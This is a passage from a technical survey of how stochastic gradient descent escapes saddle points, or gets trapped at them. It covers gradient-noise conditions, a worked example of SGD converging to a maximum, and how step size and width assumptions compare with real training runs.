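Two other findings explain why the unused gains are hard to obtain. Along positive curvature λ, the best step size was about 1/λ, as the Taylor expansion predicts. Along negative curvature, it had no clear relation to the eigenvalue, so these results don't support saddle-free Newton's 1/|λ| rule there. The second-order expansion along the most negative direction also failed for steps longer than about 0.05, where 1 is a full gradient step. On the same scale, RMSProp's steps were much shorter than 0.1.

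The second problem is that the directions of negative curvature change during training. The most negative eigenvector at step 2,500 had positive curvature at many other steps, whereas the directions of largest positive curvature stayed fairly stable. An optimiser that used the negative directions would have to keep recalculating them. This fits the language model results, where the Hessian always had a negative eigenvalue but training did not diverge along any one direction.

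Each of these gains comes from one move along one direction, and a whole training run that used such moves might gain less. The autoencoder experiment by Dauphin and colleagues remains better evidence that a method can use negative curvature over many steps, though part of the method's gain may have come from directions of positive curvature.

### When SGD's own noise is enough

The training runs that Ghorbani, Alain, Cai and their colleagues measured used standard optimisers without the added noise that the escape theorems require. Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues (2018), in *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients*, asked whether the noise from random sampling of examples can replace it. Let g be the gradient on one random example and v the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. They require a constant γ > 0 such that, at every setting of the weights,

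E[(g·v)²] ≥ γ.

Evenly spread noise gets weaker along v as d grows, but noise that meets this condition does not. Neither of their bounds depends on d.

One theorem covers gradient descent that takes a single SGD step whenever the gradient becomes small. It reaches a gradient of length ε and a curvature no lower than −√ρ·ε^0.4 in about 1/ε² steps. The other covers SGD that periodically takes a larger step, which needs about 1/ε¹⁰ steps to bring the curvature above −√ρ·ε. This bound does not depend on d, but with ρ = 1 and a curvature limit of −0.1 it gives 10¹⁰ steps, ignoring constants, against 10⁸ for SGD with added noise in the analysis of Jin and colleagues.

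Daneshmand and colleagues prove a version of the condition for learning half-spaces, where the loss is the average of φ(w·z) over inputs z of length at most 1. They assume |φ″| ≤ c|φ′|, which holds for the sigmoid. The gradient on one example is φ′(w·z)z. If v has length 1 and eigenvalue λ < 0, then

|λ| ≤ E[|φ″(w·z)|(z·v)²] ≤ c·E[|φ′(w·z)(z·v)|] ≤ c√E[(g·v)²].

The second step uses |z·v| ≤ 1. The mean square of the gradient along v is therefore at least (λ/c)², so gradients are noisier along steeper escape directions.

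They have no such proof for neural networks, but they measured the same quantity in networks with up to 32 hidden layers on MNIST, at 30 random settings of the weights. The component of the normalised gradients along v did not shrink as the networks became wider or deeper, whereas that of evenly spread noise fell as 1/d.

Random weights are usually far from any critical point, so the experiment does not show how strong the noise is near a saddle. The noise can also change direction during training. Ghorbani and colleagues examined a ResNet-32 trained for 9,000 steps without batch normalisation, which rescales the signals in each layer using statistics of the current batch. Almost 99% of the stochastic gradients' squared size lay in a few directions, mostly those of largest positive curvature. That leaves little noise in directions of negative curvature. With batch normalisation, the gradients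 were much less concentrated.

### When the noise vanishes at the saddle

The condition fails wherever every example's gradient is zero. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (Ziyin, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that SGD can settle at such a point even if it is a saddle or a maximum. Its example has a single weight w and the loss ½xw², where x changes randomly from step to step. If x is 1 or −1.1 with equal probability, the average loss is −0.025w², which has a maximum at w = 0.

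With a step size of 0.5, gradient descent multiplies w by 1.025 at every step and moves away from the maximum. SGD multiplies w by either 0.5 or 1.55. One step of each kind together multiply w by 0.775, so after 100 steps w has typically shrunk to about three millionths of its starting value. The average of w over many runs still grows about twelvefold, because w grows enormously in a few of them. In general, SGD with step size η converges to the maximum if the average of ln|1 − ηx| is negative, which here is true for step sizes between about 0.09 and 1.39.

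SGD with smaller steps escapes the saddle, but slowly. At the best step size, about 0.045, the typical w grows by 0.11% per step and takes about 12,000 steps to go from 10⁻⁶ to 1. Gradient descent with a step size of 1 takes 283 steps. Ziyin and colleagues prove that if the average of x is close enough to zero, SGD's escape becomes arbitrarily slow for every step size up to 1.

SGD can get trapped in the same way on the two-weight network if the labels are noisy. Suppose the label y is 1.1 or −1 with equal probability, and the loss is ½(uv − y)². The origin is a strict saddle of the average loss, with curvature −0.05 along (1, 1). Near the origin, each SGD step multiplies u + v by 1 + ηy and u − v by 1 − ηy. With η = 0.5, the factors are 1.55 and 0.5 for u + v, as above, and 0.45 and 1.5 for u − v. Both quantities therefore typically shrink, and SGD converges to the saddle.

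Being trapped at the origin raises the loss only slightly in this case, to 0.5525 from 0.55125 at the global minimum, because the labels are almost pure noise. If every label is 1, u + v grows by half at each step and SGD is no longer trapped. Traps of this kind occur only when noise dominates the signal, which can happen when a network has already learned the strong patterns in its data and only weak ones remain.

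Ziyin and colleagues explain that the theorem of Ge and colleagues does not rule out the trap in the Ziyin example, because the gradient errors there are proportional to w, so they have no upper bound and vanish when w is zero. Adding a little noise to each step would not be enough to escape at a step size of 0.5. The noise would keep w from being exactly zero, but the random factors would keep pulling it back. The step size would also have to be smaller, as the theorem requires.

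Extra neurons open a route out of spurious minima, but vanishing noise can also affect whether SGD takes it. SGD cannot separate exact copies of a neuron, because they receive identical gradients on every example. If the neurons differ slightly, each step multiplies the difference by a random factor, and the difference can shrink for the same reason as w.

### Step size, smoothness, width and stopping

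The escape theorems limit the step size to about 1/ℓ, where ℓ bounds the curvature. That is half the step size above which gradient descent becomes unstable in a valley of curvature ℓ. Cai and colleagues found that AdamW's step size was close to the corresponding threshold for stochastic training at many of their checkpoints. To test this, they added a term that cancelled the negative curvature and again trained on the Taylor expansion. In one example, training was stable at 0.8 and 1.0 times the real step size and diverged at 1.2 times. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) reports similar behaviour, called the edge of stability, in OLMo-2 language models with up to 7 billion weights.

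Ordinary steps are therefore about twice as long as the theorems allow, and the proofs' assumption that each step lowers the loss does not hold. However, Cai and colleagues found that training moved away from the threshold when the batches were small or after a large cut in the step size. With the highest peak step size they tried, the step size was about ten times the threshold, and the final loss was higher.

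The LeNet of Alain and colleagues uses ReLU, so its loss is not smooth, and their figures leave out any curvature that smoothing the kinks would add. The output is linear in the weights of any single layer while the pattern of active neurons stays fixed, so the negative curvature they measured must come from changing weights in different layers together.

The runs differ most in how closely they meet the width assumption. Networks that can fit CIFAR-10 perfectly come close to the over-parameterised setting. ResNet-18 on ImageNet does not, because it has on the order of ten million weights but must match over a billion numbers, a thousand outputs for each of more than a million images. The matrix J of output derivatives therefore cannot have independent rows, so the argument that every critical point where the rows are independent fits the data perfectly does not apply. Even the networks that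 fit their data are far narrower than the convergence theorems require.

People stop training when progress becomes too slow to matter, not when the gradient reaches zero. Sagun and colleagues point out that this makes the end point arbitrary, and that convergence to a local minimum might take exponentially longer. Such an end point can still be an approximate second-order critical point. In the autoencoder of Frye and colleagues, the gradient norm never fell below about 0.01 during ordinary training. At that norm, the definition allows curvature down to −0.1 if ρ, the bound on how fast the Hessian changes, is 1, and down to −1 if ρ is 100. The Taylor expansion fails quickly along directions of negative curvature, which suggests that ρ can be large. In that case, a network could meet the definition while its loss still curves strongly downward.
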